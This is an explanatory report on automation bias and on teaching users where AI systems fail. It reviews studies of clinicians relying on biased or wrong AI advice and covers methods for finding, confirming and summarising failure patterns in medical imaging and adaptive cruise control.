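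### Whether explanations reveal a failure pattern

An explanation shown with the advice might help a clinician recognise a failure without waiting for the outcome. The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make their models' logic transparent so clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

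Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the idea with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three possible causes was. The first two cases came without AI advice. Of the next six, three included predictions from a standard model and three included predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older.

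About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which coloured the areas of the X-ray that the model had used most. The heatmap for the age-biased model highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

Clinicians working without AI got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. Adding heatmaps to the biased models recovered about 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps may have undone a fair part of the harm or none of it, so they can't be relied on as a safeguard.

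The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss without heatmaps came from diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. Jabbour told the publication that the researchers had made the flaw in the heatmaps obvious and expected participants to notice it.

This trial gave participants a better chance to learn a failure pattern than the experiments with nurses and mammograms did. A patient's age is easy to see, and clinicians could get a clue from the heatmaps without knowing the outcome. But pneumonia is a plausible diagnosis in an 80-year-old, so the prediction would not have looked strange. Each clinician saw only three biased cases, mixed with three standard ones. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased based on patient demographics, so most had no reason to look for such a pattern.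 A few may have worked it out on the last biased case, too late to change their average accuracy much.

Heatmaps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a literature review. The surgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not significant. These figures combine cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether heatmaps helped the surgeons catch the AI's errors.

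Asking clinicians to predict the AI's output tests their mental model more directly. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021), radiologists used explanations to help them predict the output of an AI system for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). When they thought a pneumothorax very unlikely, their predictions were about 12 points higher if the AI had reported one than if it had not. This suggests they could partly anticipate an output they disagreed with, but the 95% credible interval ran from −2 to 27. The study also had too few observations to support a strong conclusion about how the radiologists' predictions differed when the AI was wrong.

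### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

Language models can explain a diagnosis in words, which a doctor may find easier to check than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, a 2023 model, in one of three formats, and the researchers did not correct the model's errors.

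| Format of the advice | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with working alone | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points higher (not significant) | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | 2.5 points higher (not significant) | 63.3% or 80.0% |
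| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points higher | 30.4% |

Where the last column has two figures, the first is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation and the second is for wrong diagnoses with a wrong explanation. With step-by-step reasoning, a wrong diagnosis always came with a wrong explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column does not clearly support this, because radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. The step-by-step group also received slightly better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but the advantage was not significant when they used only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis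 and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. The researchers point out that this restriction excludes cases in which the advice made a larger difference.

The ranked list appears more dangerous. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, although in three the right one was further down the list. Doctors often compare several possible diagnoses, so the list may have looked like careful work. The seven cases may also have been harder. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without the AI, and counting matching answers doesn't distinguish them from those the AI misled. The simulation with radiology residents has a similar problem, because it counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, or undue reliance on a machine's advice.

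The radiologists had little chance to learn where GPT-4 fails. Depending on the format, they saw four to seven wrong diagnoses, in cases from many areas of radiology. The researchers had not built in any pattern for them to find. A newer model would make different errors, but a doctor who saw only a few would have the same difficulty learning where it fails.

### When the system withholds doubtful advice

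Developers could have a system withhold its advice in doubtful cases rather than expect clinicians to learn where it fails. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states, again using cases of acute respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. In three of those six cases, at least one of the AI's predictions was likely to mislead. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, a message that the model deferred to the clinician replaced the predictions likely to mislead.

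The table covers only the conditions for which the prediction was likely to mislead, so accuracy without AI is lower than in the 2023 trial.

| What clinicians saw | Treatment decisions that were right | Conditions present but left untreated | Conditions absent but treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

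With the message, unnecessary treatment returned to about its original level, but clinicians still left more conditions untreated than they did without AI. They had all ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction did not mean the model was predicting that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may still have read it that way. Alternatively, conditions with a visible prediction may have come to mind more easily.

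Users of a system that withholds doubtful advice therefore still have to learn what a missing prediction means. These clinicians could not learn it by trial and error, because the survey never showed them the true diagnosis. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system can only estimate when it is wrong, so it would show some misleading predictions and withhold more of the useful ones.

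### Medical expertise and knowledge of the system

Experienced clinicians are often better at resisting wrong advice. The radiologists in the mammography experiment spanned three levels of experience, as did the nine readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Those readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without an AI system that sometimes marked one where there was none.

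| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion, then wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable: without AI, then with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7%, then 19.8% | 63.3%, then 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3%, then 24.8% | 60.0%, then 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3%, then 45.5% | 63.3%, then 63.3% |

The most experienced readers of brain scans called just as many scans unremarkable when the AI reported a false aneurysm as when it did not. Each percentage for the brain scans comes from only 30 readings, so false reports could still have some effect on these readers. After a wrong suggestion, very experienced mammography readers did better than their less experienced colleagues but were still wrong more than half the time.

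In the 2025 study of withheld predictions, misleading predictions lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points among physicians and 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter. But when the AI withheld those predictions, the share of conditions left untreated rose by about the same amount in both groups, 11 and 10 points respectively. The study was too small to formally test the differences between the groups.

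Morey and colleagues write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Their experiment is weak evidence about experience, because nearly all the participants were students. The radiologists who received GPT-4's advice averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, and many still repeated its wrong diagnoses.

The conflict is smaller than it seems, because medical expertise and knowledge of an AI system's failures protect clinicians in different ways. In the rule for accepting or overriding advice, expertise raises h, the chance that the clinician's own judgement is right, but does not by itself improve the estimate of p, the chance that the system is right. The false aneurysms included normal variations in artery shape, which a very experienced reader could recognise without knowing anything about the AI. If she also found an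 image difficult, she would need to know how the system performs on similar images.

Experience with AI tools might provide some of that knowledge. In the 2025 study, 78 clinicians had used a decision support tool in their practice. Misleading predictions lowered their accuracy by 9 points, compared with 12 points for clinicians who had not. When the AI withheld those predictions, the share of conditions they left untreated rose by 2 points, compared with 13 for the other group. But the experienced clinicians were also more likely to be older, male and physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues could not separate the effect of experience from the effects of these differences. Experience may have taught these clinicians to be cautious with AI in general, but it could not have shown them where this model failed.

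### What clinicians want to know in advance

Some clinicians ask about a system's limits before they use it. One participant in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, an interview study, wanted to know what kind of data an algorithm had learned from, what it could and could not do, and how to evaluate its outputs, but did not need to understand its code. Participants from every profession agreed that staff were not ready to work with AI, and they saw this as a risk to patients.

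A description of the training data helps only if the clinician can work out from it what errors the system will make. A clinician who learns that few of the training images came from patients aged 80 or over may suspect that the system is unreliable for these patients, but can't tell whether it will report pneumonia too often or too rarely. A clinician who is told that it reports pneumonia too often in this group knows which reports to check.

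The information should also cover errors that clinicians are unlikely to discover themselves. In the screening example, the clinician would learn from her first 500 scans that the system raises many false alarms. It would be more useful for the developer to tell her that the system misses one cancer in six, and that most of the missed cancers lie behind the heart.

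## Finding failure patterns and choosing which cases to show

Before a developer can tell a radiologist that most missed cancers lie behind the heart, someone has to find that pattern and make sure it is not a coincidence. The work has four steps: collecting failures, grouping them by what they have in common, checking each group on fresh cases, and choosing which cases to show.

### Collecting cases

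The best starting point for finding failure patterns is a test set of past cases with known correct answers, because it contains successes as well as failures. A team that runs an X-ray program on 5,000 images with known diagnoses can calculate how often the program fails overall and in any group large enough to measure. But a test set can reveal failures only on the kinds of cases it contains. If all the images came from one hospital's scanner, the team can't tell how often the program fails on images from other scanners.

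Simulation can supply some of the missing cases. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between detecting edge cases in recorded data and generating them in simulation. It also contrasts data-driven methods, which search large datasets, with knowledge-driven methods, in which experts work out what could go wrong. An expert who knows that a radar covers a narrow area can simulate a motorcycle near the edge of the lane without waiting for one to appear in a recording. Testers can also combine ordinary conditions that rarely occur together, such as moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and sudden braking. However, a simulated sensor may not behave like a real one, so a team should try to reproduce an important failure on a test track before teaching drivers about it.

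Users find failures that testers never thought of. For *fAIlureNotes*, Moore, Liao and Subramonyam (2023) interviewed ten people who research, design or manage AI products. Several released a first version quickly and then relied on user feedback and error logs to improve it. But users have to experience the failures first, and they report only the ones they notice.

Moore and colleagues built a tool for finding failures before release. A designer chooses a realistic situation, marks what a user would expect the system to recognise in a photo, and compares this with what the system actually recognises. The tool can also generate new images to try. It finds failures quickly, but because people pick images to cause trouble, the failure rate on those images is not an estimate of the rate in normal use.

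The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm involving AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses the 962 incidents it contained in March 2025 and warns that sampling bias heavily affects its statistics. For example, a large number of Tesla crashes in the database could reflect how many Teslas are on the road, or how much journalists write about them. The paper also cites several critics who argue that media reports lack the technical detail needed to prevent a repeat. The database's editors have tried to obtain accounts from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one. The database is a good source of failures to test for, but it can't show how often they happen.

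### Reviewing clinical failures

Surgeons hold morbidity and mortality meetings, where they reconstruct cases that went badly and look for changes that would prevent a repeat, without blaming individuals. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose similar meetings for errors and near misses that involve AI.

The clinician who reports a case records which tool was involved, what information it received, what it produced and what a safe output would have been. They also record any actual or potential harm. Investigators add technical details such as the model version and logs, if they can get them. A group with clinical, computing and patient safety expertise then reviews the case and makes someone responsible for correcting the problem.

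The reviewers classify each case in four parts. The table shows two of the proposal's examples, one about methotrexate, which is dangerous if a patient takes a weekly dose every day, and one about warfarin, which prevents blood clots.

| Part | What it records | Methotrexate refill | Antibiotic for a patient on warfarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that exposed the weakness | Incomplete medication history, and a pill bottle from elsewhere that suggests daily doses | An older adult on warfarin needs treatment for a urinary infection |
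| Mechanism | How the AI or the workflow created the risk | The AI relied on the wrong outside information and missed the danger of daily doses | The AI overlooked how the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect |
| Clinical pathway | How care was affected | A recommendation that could cause severe harm if the clinician accepts it | An unsuitable antibiotic and a higher risk of bleeding |
| Corrective action | What should change | An automatic check of dose frequency, and pharmacist review | An automatic interaction check, and pharmacist review |

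For training users, the trigger is usually the most valuable part. A clinician can see that a patient takes warfarin and check the AI's recommendation for that reason, even though they can't see that the AI has overlooked an interaction. The mechanism is more useful to the developer.

Two clinicians separately classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 parts. This is weak evidence that the scheme is reliable, because the clinicians' initials match those of two of the proposal's four authors, who would naturally understand the categories the same way. The agreement also doesn't show that the meetings prevent errors, and Mui and colleagues call for trials in different hospitals.

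A review also starts from a failure, so it doesn't show how often the AI handles the same situation correctly. To find out, the hospital would have to search its records for other patients on warfarin for whom the AI recommended an antibiotic.

### Grouping the cases

The simplest way to group cases is by labels that testers already have, such as the patient's age, the type of scanner or the weather. Users can easily understand these groups, but testers will find patterns only in features that someone thought to record.

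The labels also have to describe the situation before the failure. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) labels the mistakes of a simulated driving program by what happened, such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian. Developers can use these labels to trace the program's later decisions back to its mistakes in training. But a driver who hears that a car sometimes leaves the road still doesn't know where to expect it.

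Clustering doesn't require labels. A program turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers, and then groups similar cases into clusters. Testers look for clusters with many failures and try to work out what the cases have in common. They may discover a group nobody had thought of, or find that the cases share nothing a user could recognise. Failures also don't always form large clusters. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, analysed the errors of a leading question-answering model and found only a few small regions where it failed.

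A team can also group failures by what would prevent them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers could count a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it. For users, the equivalent of a fix is something they can do themselves. Suppose the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slow motorcycle on one occasion and a stopped truck on another. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) may miss the motorcycle because it is narrow and the truck because it is stationary, so an engineer might need two fixes. The driver can prepare for both by being ready to brake whenever the car ahead changes lanes.

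Conversely, failures with the same label may need different responses. For example, ACC may speed up or slow down on a bend, and a trainer should teach these failures separately. The response has to be specific, because a general one like "pay attention" would put every failure in the same group.

How a team groups failures also affects when it can stop looking for more. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a type not seen before. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If 400 tests produce nine types of failure, four of which occurred only once, the chance that the next test reveals a new type is about 4/400, or 1%. The estimate assumes that the tests resemble the cases the system will face in use.

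A team that recalculates this figure after every test and stops as soon as it looks low is likely to stop too early. Li and colleagues therefore developed an upper limit that stays valid no matter how often the team checks it.

### Checking that a pattern is real

Suppose an X-ray program fails on 12 of the 40 images in a group. The failure rate is 30%, but with so few images the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%. If the program fails on 10% of other images, it probably does worse on this group, but if it fails on 20% of them, the difference may be due to chance.

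The more groups a team examines, the more likely it is to find one that looks bad by chance. Suppose the program fails at random on 20% of all images, so there is no pattern to find, and the team examines 50 separate groups of 40 images. Each group has about a 9% chance of containing 12 or more failures, so the team can expect to find four or five such groups and is almost certain to find at least one. If the overall failure rate were 10%, the chance of finding even one such group would be only about 2%.

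The team should therefore confirm each suspicious group on cases it did not use in the search. For example, it can split the data in half at the start, search one half and check the groups on the other. It also has to write down what defines each group before looking at the second half, or it may adjust the definition to fit the new failures.

If 30 of 100 new images from the group fail, the interval narrows to about 22% to 40%. A group with a true failure rate of 20% would produce 30 or more failures only about 1% of the time. If only 21 fail, the first result was probably luck and the team should drop the pattern.

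Any failure rate the team gives users should come from the fresh cases. The team noticed the group because its failure rate was high, and chance probably contributed to that, so the original figure is likely too high.

A confirmed failure pattern can still be described by the wrong feature. If the program fails more often on patients over 80, but most of them had their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, the machine may be the cause. A clinician who had learned to distrust the program for patients over 80 would overlook its errors on younger patients who were also X-rayed in bed. The team can check by comparing the program's error rates for older and younger patients whose images came from the same type of machine.

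### Choosing exemplars

A team may confirm more patterns than users have time to learn. Mozannar and colleagues developed a method for choosing a small set of *exemplars*, real cases that each show users how the system behaves on similar cases.

In their model, a person starts with a rule of thumb for when to rely on the AI, such as whenever they are unsure of their own answer. Each exemplar teaches them what to do in a region of similar cases, and they follow that lesson there instead of the rule. If a new case falls inside several regions whose lessons conflict, the exemplars more similar to it count for more. If it falls outside every region, the person uses the rule of thumb.

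The method chooses the exemplars as follows:

1. For each case in a set with known answers, work out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right.
2. Consider every case as a possible exemplar, with regions of different sizes around it. In the strictest version, the same decision (rely on the AI or don't) must be best for every case in the region.
3. Calculate how much each exemplar and its region would reduce the errors that the person and the AI make together, and add the best one to the set.
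4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set is as large as planned.

If people learn as the model assumes and the regions are consistent, this procedure achieves at least 63% of the improvement possible with the best set of the same size. For example, if a person with no teaching would make 100 errors with the AI and the best set would reduce them to 40, the procedure's set would leave at most 62.

Because the first step compares the AI with the person, the method doesn't choose exemplars of failures that the person couldn't correct. But it needs data on which cases the person finds difficult. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on simulated learners with 30 exemplars. When the method had full information, the learners finished 6.4 percentage points below the best possible accuracy. The gap was 6.9 points when the method lacked information about their initial rule of thumb, and 13.5 points when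 it lacked information about where they made mistakes. Without any exemplars, the gap was 16.7 points. This suggests that trainers should test what users get wrong on their own, which seems to matter more than finding out what they expect of the AI.

Careful selection matters most when there is time for only a few cases. In another simulation, which used photographs of objects and animals, four carefully selected exemplars raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, and 14 raised it to 96.5%. When photographs were chosen only to represent the whole collection, accuracy was 94.6% with four and 96.5% with 14.

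Real learners work through each exemplar in four stages. They first answer the question themselves or leave it to the AI. Then they see the correct answer, the AI's answer and which of the two decisions would have been better. Next they see two contrasting cases, one just inside the region and one just outside it, along with words typical of the region. Finally, they write a rule about when to rely on the AI.

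### What people learned from exemplars

Mozannar and colleagues tried the method with 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The passages covered 11 topics, such as musicians and soccer. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 learned from nine exemplars, each on a different topic. A second group saw 18 examples selected by LIME, a technique that identifies the words a model relies on most. Like the first group, they wrote rules, but they did not see contrasting cases. The third group received no teaching.

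Everyone then answered 15 questions without feedback and could press a button to let the AI answer. Only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before pressing the button. The scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, with a maximum of 100.

| | Exemplars | LIME examples | No teaching, but AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on all questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
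| Score on questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| People who wrote the right rules | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | Not applicable |

People who learned from exemplars scored about the same overall as people with no teaching, even though the untaught group had the advantage of being able to compare the AI's answer with the passage before accepting it. The exemplars mainly helped people recognise which questions to answer themselves.

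They helped people less in deciding what to leave to the AI. Someone who used the AI only on its good topics would have scored close to 100 on the questions they left to it, so a score of 50.7 means that people often used it on topics where it was always wrong. Even those who had written the right rules scored 53.4 on these questions, although their rules were on the screen next to the passage. A trainer therefore can't assume that users who can state a failure pattern will act on it.

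Half the exemplar group did not find the right rules, even though the AI's error boundary was much simpler than a real system's. Fourteen people wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question. One wrote "AI is good at people" when the topic was something like musicians. Another 11 wrote irrelevant rules. People with the right rules scored 62.8 overall and the others scored 53.5, but careful readers may be better at both writing rules and answering questions.

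The researchers chose the nine exemplars without knowing what participants found difficult, so a set tailored to the participants might have worked better. A trainer can also improve on the experiment by reading each rule as the learner writes it and correcting it before the next exemplar.

### Choosing moments from a long recording

An X-ray is a single case, but a drive lasts for hours and is mostly uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, present a method for picking out the moments when the choice of action matters most. It applies to systems that estimate the value of each action they could take. The importance of a situation s is

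I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the system's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a, and the maximum and minimum are over all possible actions.

In an invented example, a self-driving car on an empty road assigns a value of 50 to keeping its speed, 49 to slowing down and 48 to changing lanes. The importance is only 2, because any of the three would be fine. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the values become 5 for keeping speed, 45 for slowing down and 30 for changing lanes, and the importance rises to 40.

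The program runs many simulations, scores the importance of each moment and keeps the highest-scoring ones. In Amir and Amir's experiments, it kept five, each shown in a short clip that included what happened just before and after. The five most important moments may be almost identical, so a second version of the method compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces the old one only if the new one is more important.

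Amir and Amir tested the method on programs with different amounts of training in a version of Pac-Man. Participants watched clips of two programs and chose one to play for them. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better program were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In the second, with 48 people, the version that avoids similar moments improved choices further when the two programs were hardest to tell apart.

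The clips from the start of play were especially misleading when people compared the best program with the worst, possibly because the best one took more risks early on. A driver who judges a car by its first few trips could make the same mistake.

These experiments tested whether people could tell which program was better, not whether they knew where each would fail. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that this measure of importance tends to select a program's best performance, and adds other criteria that show the program's limitations.

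The importance score's biggest weakness for finding failures is that it depends on the system's own estimates. A car that has not detected a motorcycle will give the moment a low score, although drivers need to see it. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor system may not recognise important situations, and suggest combining the estimates of several systems. A team preparing drivers could also ask people to judge which moments were dangerous.

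The formula has another problem when one possible action is always terrible. A car on a bridge could always steer over the side, so every moment on the bridge would seem important. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) instead uses the difference between the best action and the second best. In the pedestrian example, that would give an importance of 15.

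Viewers also have to work out for themselves what the clips have in common. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) cites experiments in which people's understanding of a program depended heavily on which examples they saw.

### Rare and routine cases

Failures that users meet often are not always the most important to show. In an invented example, a driver goes round a certain kind of bend 200 times a year, and ACC loses track of the car ahead 5% of those times. The driver fails to respond to only 1% of these failures. The same driver comes up behind motorcycles near the edge of the lane twice a year. ACC misses 30% of them, and without training the driver responds too late to 20% of those misses.

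The bends cause 10 failures a year and the motorcycles 0.6, but the driver fails to handle about the same number of each, 0.10 and 0.12 a year. Hitting a motorcycle is usually much worse, so if there is room for only one case, it should be the motorcycles. The driver will also learn about the bends without help. Routine cases are still worth showing to beginners, who will meet them in their first week.

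A situation that is rare for one driver can occur often across a fleet. Rahmani and colleagues count a situation as rare only if it would still occur often enough across a full fleet to be a problem. If a million cars each made one trip a day, something that happens once in 10,000 trips would occur about 100 times a day. Trainers should therefore use fleet records to estimate how common a case is, because their own experience is too limited.

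### Showing failures without exaggerating them

Seeing similar cases in which the system succeeds helps people narrow down the cause of a failure, as it did in the game with the small red circles. A trainer could show a clip of ACC missing a motorcycle near the edge of the lane, next to one clip in which it detects a motorcycle in the middle of the lane and another in which it detects a car near the edge.

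The contrasting cases in the exemplar study served the same purpose, and people who saw them were more likely to write the right rules than those who saw the LIME examples. But the two groups also saw different examples, so the contrasting cases may not explain the difference. Contrasting cases also take time that could go to other patterns, so a trainer might use them only for patterns that users are likely to misunderstand.

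Adding successes to the examples doesn't show users how often the system fails, because the trainer has chosen the proportions. Testers can also misjudge failure rates when they study a sample chosen this way. Suppose a program fails on 100 of 5,000 images, and a team studies all 100 failures along with 100 of the 4,900 successes. One group of these images contains 30 failures and 10 successes, so its failure rate appears to be 75%. But each success in the sample stands for 49 in the full set, so the full group contains about 490 successes, and its failure rate is about 6%. That is still about three times the overall rate of 2%, so it may be a pattern worth teaching.

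Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they don't give particular events too much or too little weight. For each pattern, a trainer can state how often such cases arise and how often the system fails on them. For example, a radiologist might see three X-rays with missed nodules behind the heart, with a note that about 20 in every 1,000 X-rays show a nodule there and that the program misses six of those 20.

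## Writing a summary of edge cases and teaching it

Once a team has confirmed a system's failure patterns, it has to describe them in a form that a driver can use at 65 mph and a radiologist can use between scans. Each entry in a summary of edge cases needs six parts: a condition the user can recognise before deciding, what the system does in that condition, how often it does so, how serious the result can be, what the user should do, and one real case.

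Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions of an AI system's failures be actionable, simple and significant. An actionable description tells people whether to override the system and what to do instead. Descriptions should be simple because too much detail about an AI system can make people notice fewer of its errors. A significant failure is one that is common or has serious consequences. Teams should leave out other failures, because people begin to ignore messages that appear all the time.

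### One limitation written in two ways

A typical warning about adaptive cruise control (ACC) might read: "ACC may not detect some vehicles, such as motorcycles. Always stay alert and be ready to take over." The table shows a more usable entry for the same limitation. The figures and the case are invented, and a real entry would take them from tests of the same car model.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
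| When | You see a motorcycle ahead in your lane, to the left or right of the middle. |
| What ACC may do | Fail to detect it. Your car then keeps its speed or accelerates to the speed you have set. |
| How often | In tests of this model, ACC missed 6 of 20 motorcycles near the edge of the lane, 1 of 20 in the middle and none of 40 cars. |
| How serious | A collision could kill the rider. |
| What to do | Brake as soon as you see the motorcycle. Do not wait to see whether ACC slows the car. |
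| A case | On a test track, a car with ACC set to 70 mph was following another at 65. The car ahead changed lanes, revealing a motorcycle near the left edge of the lane. ACC sped up, and the test driver had to brake hard. |

The typical warning is true, but a driver who is already alert would do nothing differently after reading it. It doesn't mention the rider's position or that the car may speed up. "Be ready to take over" may even encourage the driver to wait and see what ACC does.

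The usable entry gives counts such as "6 of 20" because "30%" alone would not show that the testers tried only 20 motorcycles. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. The figures for cars and for motorcycles in the middle of the lane show where ACC usually works, so the driver has less reason to stop using it altogether.

The advice in an entry should depend on how much harm an unnecessary override could do. Braking for a motorcycle that ACC has detected does little harm, but a doctor who ignored an X-ray program on every image in a group where it performs poorly might make more errors than the program does. The doctor's entry should instead list what to check, for example: "If the program reports a clear image, look behind the heart. It misses about 6 in 20 nodules there."

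The ACC entry is about 130 words long. Forty entries of that length, roughly one for each circumstance in Kia's manual, would total more than 5,000 words. A team therefore has to leave out minor limitations and combine those that require the same response, such as the slow motorcycle and the stopped truck.

### Short descriptions on the screen

Cabrera and colleagues tested brief descriptions of an AI system's weaknesses with 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. The simulated AI was right on 95% of ordinary cases, 40% of cases in one weak group and 20% in another. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw the AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers plus a description whenever a case belonged to a weak group. For example, they might read that the AI was 20% accurate on this type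 of case.

| Task | Weak groups | Overall accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with working alone | Accuracy in the weak groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points higher (95% interval 6 to 22) | No significant differences |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant differences |
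| Birds | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker | About 8 points higher (0 to 16) | Higher than with AI alone for woodpeckers only |

The point estimates are the midpoints of the intervals that the researchers reported.

The descriptions look less effective when people who saw them are compared with people who saw only the AI's answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between these two groups in any of the three tasks. The descriptions helped most clearly with telling two woodpecker species apart. People could do this on their own, did worse when they saw the AI's answers, and did better again when a description warned them.

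With satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, and those with the AI corrected its errors without being warned about them. The fake reviews show why an entry needs to include an instruction. The AI was wrong on four out of five reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Because a review could only be truthful or fake, anyone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer on these reviews would have been right four times out of five. But the descriptions gave only the AI's accuracy, and Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override it. An instruction to choose the opposite answer might have worked better.

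People who saw descriptions also relied more on the AI in cases without one. This was sensible in the experiment, because the AI was right on 95% of those cases. But a real team may have overlooked a group of cases where the system does poorly, and users may then take the lack of a warning to mean that the system is reliable there. A summary should therefore list what the team did not test, such as ACC in snow or an X-ray program on images from a portable machine.

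The descriptions made no significant difference to how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. With 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People also needed practice to benefit from the descriptions. In the review task, those who had them started at about the same accuracy as those who saw only the AI's answers, then improved by about 0.6 points per review, or 18 points over the 30 reviews.

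The experiment differed from most real use in two ways. The AI was usually wrong in the weak groups, so people were usually right to override it. A real system may fail more often than normal in a group and still be right most of the time. The descriptions also appeared exactly when they applied, so people did not have to remember them or recognise the cases they described.

### Rules taught in lessons

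In the exemplar experiment described earlier, only half the learners wrote the right rules. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to write the rules instead. The program first looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI when they shouldn't, or don't when they should. It then gives a language model descriptions of cases inside and outside each group and prompts it to write a rule that separates them.

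The program checks each draft of the rule by finding the best-fitting case outside the group and the worst-fitting case inside it. The language model then rewrites the rule to account for both. In the paper's example, the first draft described a highway at night in various kinds of weather. The program found a busy city street at night that resembled this description, and the final version specified a highway without much traffic. Someone writing an entry by hand can test it the same way.

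In each lesson, learners judge one case with the AI's answer available, then find out whether they and the AI were right. Next, they see the rule, how accurate people and the AI are on that group, and more cases from it. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The researchers tried the lessons on two tasks. In one, people decided whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. Each group had 50 people, and each person judged 20 photographs in each condition. In the other, people answered 15 multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, which also explained each answer in one sentence. Some participants also saw on-screen recommendations about whether to use the AI's answer.

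| What people had | Traffic lights: accuracy | Seconds per photograph | Questions: accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.5% | 5.4 | 52.8% | 30.6 |
| AI | 77.2% | 7.8 | 75.0% | 23.6 |
| AI and lessons | 82.6% | 5.9 | 74.4% | 21.0 |
| AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 8.7 | 69.8% | 29.5 |
| AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 7.6 | 73.7% | 22.9 |

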